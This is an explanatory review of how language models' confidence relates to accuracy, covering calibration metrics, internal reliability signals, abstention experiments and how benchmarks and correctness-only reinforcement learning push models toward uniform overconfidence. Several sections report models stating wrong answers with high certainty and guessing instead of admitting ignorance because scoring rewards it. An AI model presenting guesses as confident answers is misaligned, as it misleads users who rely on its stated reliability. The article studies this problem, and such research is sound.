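# Training language models to be confident only where they are reliable

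## What it means for a model's confidence to be right

Calibration is the agreement between how confident a model's answers are and how often they are right. People ask large language models about everything from algebra to case law, and the quality of the answers varies a great deal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes the abilities of current systems as "jagged": a system that excels on difficult tests can fail at some basic tasks, and performance tends to drop in languages that are scarce in its training data. The confidence of the answers often varies much less. On *MSQA* (2026), a set of factual questions from many languages and cultures, most of the models tested got only 20 to 50% of answers right even where they reported more than 90% confidence.

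This mismatch raises two questions. Can training make a model tell its strong subjects from its weak ones and express less confidence in the weak ones? Does answering well in its strong subjects require a model to be overconfident in its weak ones? Answering either question clearly requires defining "confidence", because researchers use the word for at least three different measures.

### How a language model produces an answer

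A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given any stretch of text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the final answer.

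The probabilities come from training, which has several stages. In pretraining, the model processes a very large amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, to make the tokens that really came next more probable. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not yet behave like an assistant. Developers then refine it. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it on example inputs paired with the outputs they want. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, a person or a program scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more probable.

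For mathematics and programming, the score can come from an automatic check. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) defines the standard reward as 1 for an answer that matches the known solution and 0 for any other. Correctness-only reinforcement learning is training that rewards only checkably right answers. Papers usually call it RLVR, for "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". Its most common algorithm is GRPO, which scores each output against others that the model gave to the same question. Out-of-domain questions are of a kind that a round of training didn't include, such as law questions after training on mathematics alone.

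### Three readings of confidence

Answer probability is the probability that the model's output distribution gives to the answer it chose. For a multiple-choice question, you take the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D at the point where the answer belongs, rescale them to add up to 1, and keep the largest. There is no standard way to compute it for free text. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in the response, so longer responses tend to get lower values. Damani and colleagues average over only the tokens of the final answer.

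Both recipes measure confidence in a wording rather than in a claim. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that can name the capital of France with "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". The probability is split among the three, so the probability of any one wording understates the model's confidence in the answer. A chain of thought can make the measured confidence too high, because a reasoning model has typically settled on its answer before the final statement of it. The last few tokens then have probabilities close to 1 whether or not the reasoning was sound.

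Output consistency avoids the problem of wording. One asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning, and takes the share of the largest group. If seven out of ten answers mean Paris, the consistency is 70%. The measure requires several runs per question, and it shows only how concentrated the answers are, so a model that gives the same wrong answer all ten times scores 100%.

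Stated confidence, also called verbalized confidence, is what the model expresses in its output, as a number or in words such as "probably". It is the only form of confidence that an ordinary user sees, and it is imprecise when expressed in words. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, showed native speakers of seven languages a range of hedged answers and asked for the lowest and highest confidence that each could convey. The ranges averaged 22 to 29 percentage points, depending on the language. Japanese speakers read the most confident phrases as weaker than speakers of the other six languages did.

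These readings often disagree about the same answer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared stated confidence with answer probability in 30 openly available models on eight classification tasks. Question by question, the average correlation was 0.135, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Part of the reason is that many models put nearly all their stated scores in a narrow band near the top, which leaves little variation to correlate with answer probability. Terranova and colleagues compared the readings on 23 open models of modest size. On multiple-choice questions, answer probability matched accuracy best, followed in order by output consistency, hedging words and stated numbers. In a smaller check with free-text answers, hedging words did somewhat better than answer probability.

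A finding that training made a model "more confident" may concern the model's probabilities, the agreement between its repeated answers, or the wording of those answers. A result about one of these may not hold for the others.

### Calibration, discrimination and their measures

Here, *q* is the confidence attached to an answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *a* is the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model is calibrated if, at every level of confidence, the share of right answers equals that level. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are right. Discrimination is the degree to which right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, regardless of whether the confidence levels match the share of answers that are right.

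The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) · |accₖ − confₖ|

Here N is the number of answers, nₖ the number in group k, accₖ the share of that group that is right, and confₖ its average confidence. The best possible ECE is zero. How the answers are grouped affects the result a little, and some researchers use a smoothed version instead. *Beyond ECE* (Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja, 2026) raises a more serious objection, that ECE gives a five-point gap between confidence and accuracy the same weight at every confidence level. A model that is five points overconfident makes 50 errors per hundred answers instead of the implied 45 when its confidence is 55%, but twice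 as many as implied, ten instead of five, when its confidence is 95%.

Discrimination has its own standard measure, AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It has a simple interpretation. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random; AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher confidence, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(q₊ > q₋) + ½ · P(q₊ = q₋)

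where q₊ is the confidence of the right answer and q₋ that of the wrong one. Chance level is 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Only the order matters, so any rescaling that preserves the order leaves AUROC unchanged. The value can differ widely between subjects. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, measured it for the stated confidence of three open reasoning models. It averaged 0.79 on a broad set of mathematics questions, 0.64 in history and 0.57 in law, where the stated numbers ordered the answers hardly better than a coin would.

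The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

Brier score = (1/N) · Σᵢ (qᵢ − aᵢ)²

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. If an answer has a true chance *p* of being right and the model states confidence *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which simplifies to (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). Lower scores are better. The second term does not depend on *q*, and the first is zero only when *q* equals *p*. Some training methods base their reward on this score because a model cannot improve its expected score by overstating or understating its confidence.

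### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 60 questions in mathematics and 40 in law. It gets 90% of the mathematics right (54 answers) and 30% of the law (12 answers), for 66 right answers out of 100. Its answers stay fixed while its stated confidence varies.

| Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% on every question | 0 | 0.5 | 0.224 |
| 90% in mathematics, 30% in law | 0 | 0.82 | 0.138 |
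| 95% on every question | 0.29 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| 99% in mathematics, 80% in law | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

The model that attaches 66% to everything is perfectly calibrated, because 66% of its answers are right, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust. Its confidence is uniform, meaning it is the same on every question, whatever the model's chance of being right. Martin-Maroto and colleagues point out that uniform confidence equal to the average accuracy always has an ECE of zero and carries no information about individual answers. The 95% model is also uniform, but it is overconfident by 29 points. Real models can be even worse calibrated. On *MSQA*, the ECE was 0.34 for GPT-5.2-high, the best calibrated model, and 0.68 for Qwen3-Next.

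The model that gives 90% in mathematics and 30% in law is equally well calibrated and far more informative. Its 66 right answers and 34 wrong ones form 66 × 34 = 2,244 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In 1,512 of these, the right answer is in mathematics and the wrong one in law, so the right one has the higher confidence. In another 660, both answers are in the same subject and have equal confidence. In the remaining 72, the wrong answer has the higher confidence. Counting ties as half gives 1,842 out of 2,244, or 0.82. The score is below 1 because the model uses one number for a whole subject, so its six wrong answers in mathematics get the same 90% as the 54 right ones.

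The difference matters when a model is allowed to abstain, meaning decline to answer because it does not know. If the rule is to abstain below 50% confidence, the model whose confidence varies by subject abstains on the law questions and gets 90% of the rest right. The model that gives 66% confidence on every question can only answer all of them or none, whatever the threshold.

Nakkiran and colleagues stress that calibration is always relative to a set of questions. The model that gives 66% confidence on every question is calibrated only for this particular mix of mathematics and law. On law questions alone, its ECE rises from 0 to 0.36. The model that gives 90% on mathematics and 30% on law stays calibrated on any mix of the two.

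Nearly constant confidence, like the flat 66% in the worked example, occurs in practice. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the confidence readings on 842 questions, of which the models got about 28% right. After a statistical correction, stated confidence had a lower ECE than output consistency because it stayed near the average accuracy. But it had only half the resolution, which measures how far accuracy at each confidence level departs from overall accuracy. Resolution is one term in the Murphy decomposition, a standard way of splitting the Brier score. In the worked example, it accounts for the whole improvement in Brier score from 0.224 to 0.138.

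The model with 99% and 80% has the reverse fault. It ranks the answers exactly as well as the one with 90% and 30%, but its numbers are far too high, especially in law. Damani and colleagues found a similar pattern in answer probability on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require a model to combine facts from several passages. Answer probability had the highest AUROC of all the methods they compared there, 0.72, but its ECE was 0.36. This fault is comparatively easy to fix by relabelling 99% as 90% and 80% as 30%. Relabelling cannot fix a model that gives 95% to everything, because any new number would still be the same for law and mathematics.

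Yet the model with 99% and 80% confidence gets a slightly worse Brier score than the one with a flat 66%, because the score combines calibration and discrimination. For reasons like these, *CALIBER* (2026), a study of confidence before and after reasoning, reports ECE, Brier score and AUROC side by side. For a model with strong and weak subjects, AUROC across subjects and ECE within each subject are the most informative, because a model with uniform confidence cannot do well on both.

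### Three claims about uniform confidence

The idea that a capable model must be confident everywhere contains three claims, each using a different sense of "confident". Any one of them could be true while the others are false.

Ma and colleagues argue mathematically that training for accuracy must make a model's output distribution sharp on every question. Under correctness-only reinforcement learning, the expected reward on a question is the total probability of the right outputs, so a model can maximise it by putting all its probability on one right output. They add that this sharpness should carry over to similar questions, including some where the favoured output is wrong. Their proof supports less than their proposition, because it shows only that one optimum is sharp, and a model that spreads all its probability over several right outputs earns the same reward.

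Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) offer a more practical argument in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*. They rewarded models only for low entropy, meaning a peaked rather than a spread-out distribution, and scores rose on most of the mathematics and science tests they tried. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) attaches two conditions to such results, that the model already gives useful probability to good solutions and that its confidence correlates with correctness on the questions at hand. One would expect both conditions to fail in a subject where the model is weak. The whole argument is also only about answer probability, and leaves open what number or hedge the model should put next to a sharply peaked answer.

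Nothing in the definitions requires a calibration goal to reduce accuracy, and all four models in the worked example have 66 right answers. Any loss of accuracy would have to come from the training process. Ma and colleagues attribute it to the gradients, the directions in which training moves the weights. In an overconfident model where confidence and correctness rise together, a step that makes right outputs more probable also raises confidence, while a step towards calibration has to lower it, so the two partly cancel. Their derivation assumes that confidence comes from the same output probabilities that determine the answer. Damani and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion for a model that states its confidence as a separate number. They prove that a suitable combined reward favours giving the answer most likely to be right, with an honest estimate of that likelihood. Even if calibration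 did reduce accuracy, uniform confidence would not be necessary, though avoiding it would mean accepting some loss of accuracy.

The last claim is that expressed doubt is a single setting inside the model, which training cannot raise or lower for some subjects alone. A finding in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) makes this plausible. They compared a model's internal activations on questions it answered with hedges and questions it answered flatly, and found that a single direction separated the two. Pushing the activations along that direction made answers more hedged, and pushing the other way made them more assertive. A direction extracted from one set of trivia questions had the same effect on two other sets. If one direction controls all hedging, training a model to hedge more on law might also make it hedge more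 on mathematics.

However, a model can have different values along a single direction for different questions. Ji and colleagues could find the direction only because the model's position along it already varied between questions. We don't yet know whether training on weak subjects shifts that position only for questions in those subjects or for all questions. Answering this requires measuring the model's confidence in its strong subjects before and after such training.

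## What a model already registers about its own reliability

A model can learn to report its chance of being right only if something inside it varies with that chance. Otherwise, training could do little more than teach it a list of hard topics. Experiments since 2022 have found such a signal in models not trained to report it. On many kinds of question, the signal separates right answers from wrong ones much better than random guessing would, and it affects whether a model answers or abstains. Its main weakness is that wrong answers based on strong associations produce much the same signal as right ones.

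### Self-evaluation in early models

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied whether Anthropic's base models register how reliable their answers are. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, gave answer probabilities close to its actual accuracy, and calibration generally improved with model size. Both accuracy and calibration fell when "none of the above" replaced the last option, which meant the models had to judge whether any listed answer was right instead of only comparing the answers with one another.

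For free-text answers, the researchers used a measure called P(True). The model first answers a question. A new prompt then shows it the question and the proposed answer and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model gives to option A. Because the verdict is always one of two letters, its probability isn't split among different wordings.

Without examples in the prompt, P(True) stayed near 50% and was poorly calibrated. Twenty worked examples improved its calibration more than its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own attempts at the question also helped, mainly when the answers were short. With these aids, the largest model's answers with a P(True) above 50% were right much more often than its answers overall.

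A further measure, P(IK), short for "probability that I know", estimates the model's chance of success before it has proposed an answer. To train it, the researchers added a small output layer to the model and sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know", which taught the layer to output about two thirds. The training also adjusted the weights of the whole model, so P(IK) doesn't purely measure what the model registered beforehand. But trivia questions can't teach a model which sums it gets wrong, so if P(IK) also works on arithmetic, it must draw on something the model already had.

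The researchers compared a version trained only on trivia with one trained on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and Python programming. Neither was trained on the school mathematics problems.

| Test questions | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier score, trivia only | Brier score, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
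| Story completion | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python programming | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| School mathematics | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

Discrimination carried over from trivia to every other task, though only weakly to story completion and school mathematics. Calibration carried over less well. In arithmetic, the version trained only on trivia ranked the questions almost as well as the version trained on arithmetic, but its Brier score was more than four times as high because its confidence scores were inaccurate. Most of these errors were underestimates, and in story completion it gave nearly every item a low score.

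P(IK) might only measure how hard a question is for any model. To check, Kadavath and colleagues trained two models of the same size on different pretraining data and compared their scores on trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 46% on the questions only it got right and 41% on those only model B got right. Model B's averages were 48% on its own questions and 41% on A's. Each model scored only slightly higher on its own questions, so the scores contained only a little information specific to each model. A general measure of difficulty can still help identify weak subjects, but it wouldn't reveal a subject that most models handle well and the model in question does not.

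P(IK) also depended on more than the question's topic. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article with the answer, although the training had used only questions without accompanying text.

### Semantic entropy

Another way to read the signal is to ask the same question repeatedly and measure how much the meaning of the answers varies. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced a measure of this called semantic entropy. A program samples several answers and puts two of them in the same group if each implies the other. It then adds up the probabilities within each group and computes the entropy over the groups:

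SE(x) = −Σ_c p(c | x) · log p(c | x), where p(c | x) = Σ_{s in c} p(s | x)

Here x is the question, c is a group of answers with the same meaning, and s is a particular wording. If the model's probabilities are unavailable, we can estimate p(c | x) by the share of sampled answers in each group.

Semantic entropy is zero when all the answers have the same meaning and rises as their meanings vary more. It is a finer measure than output consistency, which uses only the size of the largest group of answers with the same meaning. If seven of ten answers mean the same thing, output consistency is 70% whatever the other three are. With natural logarithms, semantic entropy is 0.61 if those three agree with one another and 0.94 if all three differ.

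*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets, with ten samples per question. The questions covered trivia, general knowledge, the life sciences and mathematical word problems. Semantic entropy predicted which answers were wrong with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for both ordinary entropy over wordings and a detector trained on the models' internal activations. The detector did worse when its training questions came from a different set than the test questions, a problem semantic entropy avoids because it needs no training examples.

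The method targets errors that vary from one attempt to the next. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may name the right variant of a protein on some attempts and a wrong one on others. Like output consistency, the method misses errors that a model makes every time. Farquhar and colleagues trace these errors to causes such as common misconceptions in the training data.

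### A signal and a threshold

All these methods show that an observer can extract a signal from a model. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) examines whether the signal also governs what the model does. It describes abstention in two stages. The model first forms a confidence signal, and a decision rule then compares that signal with a threshold.

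They tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B, all without written-out reasoning. The main test used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, which the researchers had converted to multiple choice with four options. The experiment had four phases:

1. The models answered every question, with no option to abstain. The researchers recorded the answer probability, then showed each model its own answer and asked it to choose one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".
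2. The models saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt told them to choose it if no answer was clearly correct.
3. The researchers altered Gemma's internal activations to raise or lower its confidence.
4. The prompt told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a given threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100%.

The raw answer probabilities were much too high, so the researchers first corrected them using a separate set of 1,000 questions. They used temperature scaling, which divides the scores from which the model computes its probabilities by a constant. The constant was 4.1 for GPT-4o and 29.3 for DeepSeek, where 1 would mean no change.

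To test whether confidence in phase 1 predicted abstention in phase 2, they fitted a logistic model:

Pr(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β_C · confidence + β_D · difficulty), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Difficulty is measured by how often GPT-4o answered the question correctly over 20 runs with the options in different orders. The implied threshold is the confidence at which the model is equally likely to answer or abstain. At that point the expression inside σ is zero, so the threshold is −(β₀ + β_D · difficulty) / β_C.

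For GPT-4o, ten more points of confidence in phase 1 lowered the probability of abstaining by about 12 points. The standardised effect of confidence was 0.99, roughly ten times that of difficulty, of the question's wording and topic, or of how easily a search could find relevant text on Wikipedia. But confidence was far from a complete explanation. The pseudo-R², a rough counterpart of the share of variation explained, was 0.11 for confidence alone and 0.14 with all the other factors included.

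The four models differed greatly in how often they abstained:

| Model | Right answers in phase 1 | Abstained in phase 2 | Implied threshold | AUROC, answer probability | AUROC, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64% | 57% | 77% | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55% | 27% | 38% | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 68% | 82% | 74% | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 80B | 66% | 44% | 68% | 0.70 | 0.60 |

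DeepSeek was the most accurate model and abstained most, although every question had a right answer among its options. Gemma was the least accurate and abstained least. Abstention rate is therefore a poor measure of a model's knowledge. The threshold for GPT-4o is less certain than the others, because the paper's coefficients for confidence alone imply about 56% rather than 77%. The AUROC values come from the 1,000 main questions. The paper reports higher values for the calibration step, such as 0.90 for GPT-4o.

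A model that answers everything may have a poor signal of its own reliability, or a good signal and a threshold so low that it never abstains. Training that only raises the threshold makes the model abstain more in every subject, including its strong ones. Only a better signal lets it abstain more in law without also abstaining on mathematics questions it would have got right.

### Changing the signal from inside

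To test whether confidence causes abstention or only predicts it, Kumaran and colleagues intervened in Gemma directly. They took 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly, 25 on which its best answer was far more probable than abstaining and 25 on which the gap was small. They calculated the difference between the two groups' average activations, then added or subtracted a small multiple of it while Gemma answered 500 other questions.

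Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions without any intervention, on 66.5% when pushed towards low confidence, and on 7.0% when pushed towards high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% when pushed towards low confidence and 53.7% when pushed towards high confidence, as would be expected if the high-confidence push made it attempt questions it would otherwise have skipped.

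The researchers then used a mediation analysis, a statistical method for splitting an effect among its possible routes. They attributed 67.1% of the effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to the real answers, and 26.2% to a change in how readily Gemma abstained at a given level of confidence. This split deserves some caution because the supposed cause overlaps heavily with the outcome. The measured shift includes the probability of the "abstain" option, and Gemma always chose its most probable option. The intervention shows that a direction inside Gemma controls whether it answers, but it gives weaker evidence that the direction represents the chance of being right.

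Phase 4 changed the instructed threshold instead of the signal. If a model had 80% confidence in an answer and followed the instructions exactly, it would switch from answering to abstaining when the threshold passed 80%. GPT-4o switched at about 46%, Gemma at 54%, Qwen at 67% and DeepSeek at 76%, so all four abstained more readily than the prompt told them to. For GPT-4o, the instructed threshold and the confidence from phase 1 had nearly equal effects, 1.03 and 1.09 in standardised units. The prompt's wording also mattered, because Gemma almost never abstained at thresholds below 80% under the prompt written for the other models, so the researchers picked a better one from 20 paraphrases.

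Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60. Yet it helped to predict abstention in all four models even after controlling for answer probability, although the gain for DeepSeek in phase 4 was tiny. Stated confidence and answer probability correlated at only 0.32 to 0.43. Stated confidence evidently contains some information about what the model will do that answer probability lacks, though it is a worse guide to whether the answer is right.

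Kumaran and colleagues suggest that answer probability and stated confidence each reflect part of a richer internal state. In Gemma, a linear formula applied to the activations just before the answer explained 58% of the variation in answer probability and 39% of the variation in stated confidence. The same activations predicted only weakly whether the answer was right, with an AUROC of 0.59. Any information they held about correctness beyond the two confidence measures was unrelated to whether the model abstained.

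### Declining as the default

*Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that Claude declines to answer by default. A circuit, meaning a set of connected components inside the model, promotes a "can't answer" response unless something suppresses it. Familiar names suppress it, so Claude tends to answer questions about famous people and admit ignorance when asked about unknown ones.

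The circuit can misfire when the model recognizes a name but lacks the fact in question. The name still suppresses the "can't answer" response, and the model invents a plausible answer. A judge's name may appear thousands of times in the training data without the date of a particular ruling, so recognizing the name doesn't mean the model can reliably give the date. The finding concerns Claude, and the experiments of Kumaran and colleagues don't show whether the models they tested contain a similar circuit.

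### What models state without special training

Users don't see these internal measures, so it matters how well a model can state its confidence when asked. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi et al., September 2026) tested this with DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model answered 100 trivia questions and stated its confidence in each answer. After dropping one question with a disputed answer, the researchers found an AUROC of 0.96 and an ECE of 0.03 for DeepSeek, and an AUROC of 0.94 and an ECE of 0.05 for Claude.

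These are excellent scores, but they rest on only nine wrong answers from DeepSeek and eight from Claude. One more DeepSeek error, stated with more confidence than any of its right answers, would have lowered its AUROC from 0.96 to 0.86. Mislabeled answers had a similar effect. The automatic scoring had marked four right answers from DeepSeek and three from Claude as wrong, which made the models look overconfident.

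The confidence scores also depended on how the researchers asked for them. They kept the answers fixed and reworded the request, for example by asking for the chance that the answer was wrong. The scores moved by 4 to 8 points on average, and the rewording alone moved between 4 and 9% of the answers across an 80% confidence threshold.

Results were less favourable for longer texts. DeepSeek wrote 100 claims for short biographies, of which 88 could be checked against Wikipedia. Its confidence averaged 92% for the 83 supported claims and 83% for the five false ones. It usually gave supported claims higher confidence than false ones (AUROC 0.88), but a reader who saw 83% would hardly expect the claim to be false.

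Terranova and colleagues ran a much larger study in November 2026, with 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. When the 23 open models they tested stated confidence as a number, they tended to give multiples of five and sometimes gave less than 25%, which is too low even for a blind guess among four options. Asking for an expression of confidence also made the models' internal answer probabilities less well calibrated. Their average ECE was 0.11 when the models only picked an option and 0.28 when they also had to add a hedge, following examples in the prompt.

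AUROCs near 0.95 for trivia and near 0.55 for SimpleQA are compatible because the two studies used different models, questions and prompts. Meyer and colleagues tested newer models on questions that those models got right more than 90% of the time. Kumaran and colleagues used hard questions with plausible wrong options and asked for the confidence in a separate prompt. With all these differences, we can't tell how much of the gap reflects progress in the models. The confidence a model states can be informative even without training for it, but a high AUROC on easy trivia doesn't guarantee a high one in a subject where the model is weak.

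### Errors that look like knowledge

Most of these signals measure how strongly a model favours an answer, and a model can strongly favour a false one. Meyer and colleagues had models attempt each question three more times. DeepSeek repeated its original error in all three attempts for four of its nine wrong answers, and Claude did so for two of its eight. Any measure based on agreement between attempts would rate the models as certain in those six cases.

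Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, traced this blind spot to the way models recall facts. Text about Barack Obama often mentions Chicago, and this association helps a model complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" with an acceptable answer. The same association can lead it to wrongly complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". By contrast, a model with no information about an obscure person's birthplace has to guess.

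To separate the two kinds of error, the researchers gave LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 factual statements to complete. They blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the place where the answer appears, then measured how much the output distribution changed. They counted a wrong answer as an association error if the change was larger than the average for right answers, and as a guess otherwise. LLaMA gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 association errors and 7,381 guesses.

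Answer probability distinguished LLaMA's guesses from its right answers with an AUROC of 0.86, but for association errors the AUROC was 0.49, no better than chance. The best detector trained on internal activations reached 0.93 for guesses and 0.69 for association errors. Mistral showed the same pattern. Association errors resemble right answers partly by definition, because they are selected for depending on the subject's name as strongly as right answers do. But the definition doesn't use answer probability, which still couldn't separate the two.

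Guesses made up 84% of LLaMA's errors, so the signal could catch most errors. The rest were association errors, which were concentrated among well-known subjects. Cheang and colleagues sorted the subjects into three groups by Wikipedia page views. Association errors made up 1% of all answers in the least popular group and 14% in the most popular, where they accounted for 29% of the errors. Doubt is therefore hardest to detect on familiar subjects, which people may ask about most. Training a model to decline to answer also worked much less well for association errors than for guesses.

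A model can give a wrong answer with high certainty even when it has the right one stored. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) documents such cases in Llama and Gemma models, with high answer probability and low semantic entropy. The same models gave many right answers with low certainty. *HACK* (2025) found that 9 to 43% of the errors models made despite having the relevant knowledge came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty.

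This blind spot limits discrimination more than calibration. In the most popular group, LLaMA's answers were 52% right, 14% association errors and 34% guesses. A model that could recognise all its guesses, but couldn't tell its association errors from its right answers, would be calibrated on the answers that weren't guesses if it stated 79% confidence in each, because 52 out of 66 would be right. It could accurately state how often its recall fails in a subject, but not identify which answers were wrong. That would take evidence from outside the model, such as a search or a reference work.

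## Why standard training makes models sound sure of everything

A model can be internally uncertain and still answer every question in the same assured tone. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. On three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The variation shows that the model had little information about the date, but a user who asked once would have seen a single date with no sign of doubt. Several parts of standard training encourage this behaviour, some by affecting the model's probabilities and others by affecting its willingness to answer or its tone.

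### Pretraining produces errors but little overconfidence

A pretrained model gives many wrong answers, but its probabilities should be roughly calibrated. Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p(x), where p(x) is the probability the model gives to a text x from the training data. Suppose the texts that a model gives high probability make up a larger share of its own output than of real text. Scaling those probabilities down by a constant factor would then lower the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that the slope of the loss with respect to this factor equals the size of the mismatch between the two shares, so a model at a minimum of the loss should have almost no mismatch. Their argument covers only a single probability cutoff, and a small mismatch there is a weaker condition than a low ECE.

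Base models calibrated in this way still make errors. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one it hasn't learned. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated base model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, one would expect at least 20% of the model's answers about birthdays to be wrong. A system that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and replied "I don't know" to all others would avoid these errors, but its output would not resemble ordinary text.

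The best-known evidence that later training damages calibration comes from charts OpenAI published in 2023. GPT-4's answer probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterwards. Newer experiments on open models help show which parts of the later training are responsible.

### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for any other response. An answer with probability *p* of being right therefore has an expected score of *p*, while "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing has the higher expected score whenever *p* is above zero, even if it is only 1 in 365. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under such scoring, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer.

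The model in the earlier worked example gets 90% of 60 mathematics questions and 30% of 40 law questions right, so it would score 66 by answering everything. If it abstained on law, it would score 54, although it would give only 6 wrong answers instead of 34. Deducting a point for each wrong answer would reverse the ranking, with 32 points for answering everything and 48 for abstaining on law.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests that were prominent on public leaderboards in mid-2025 to find out how common right-or-wrong scoring is. The tests included GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems. Nine of the ten gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. A fair reply with problems such as factual errors gets 5 or 6, and a reply that doesn't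 help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, so "I don't know" could score lower than an answer containing invented facts. Ten tests are a small sample, and some less prominent tests include questions to which "I don't know" is the right answer. But Google and OpenAI have both reported results on several of the ten when presenting their models.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language account of this research, notes that tests don't directly cause the errors. They affect models through developers, who want high scores and choose training methods accordingly. The argument also concerns whether a model answers at all, rather than the confidence it states. If a grader checks only the final answer, "probably 7 March" earns as much as "7 March", so right-or-wrong scoring neither rewards nor penalises hedging.

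### What correctness-only reinforcement learning optimises

In correctness-only reinforcement learning, the right-or-wrong score becomes the training signal itself. For a question *x*, let π(y | x) be the probability that the model produces the response *y*, and let R(y) be 1 if that response is right and 0 if it is wrong. The expected reward is

J = Σ_y π(y | x) · R(y)

which is the total probability of all the right responses. Ma and colleagues treat maximising J as a linear programming problem. The possible distributions over responses form a geometric solid with flat faces, and each corner is a distribution that puts all its probability on a single response. A linear function such as J always reaches its maximum at one or more corners. Here, those are the corners where a right response has probability 1.

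A model earns the same reward on a question whether it puts all its probability on one right response or spreads it over several, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix. But it maximizes reward only if it puts no probability on wrong responses, so a model that reached this optimum would be justified in its certainty on that question. Overconfidence arises on questions where training falls short of the optimum and on questions it never covered. On these questions, a model may keep the sharp distribution it has learned without having the right answer.

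Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with GRPO. They used the probabilities of its output to track its confidence on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and became more uniform, with its variance falling from 0.006 to about 0.001. Among the groups of answers whose confidence exceeded their accuracy, the average gap between the two widened from 0.312 to 0.362.

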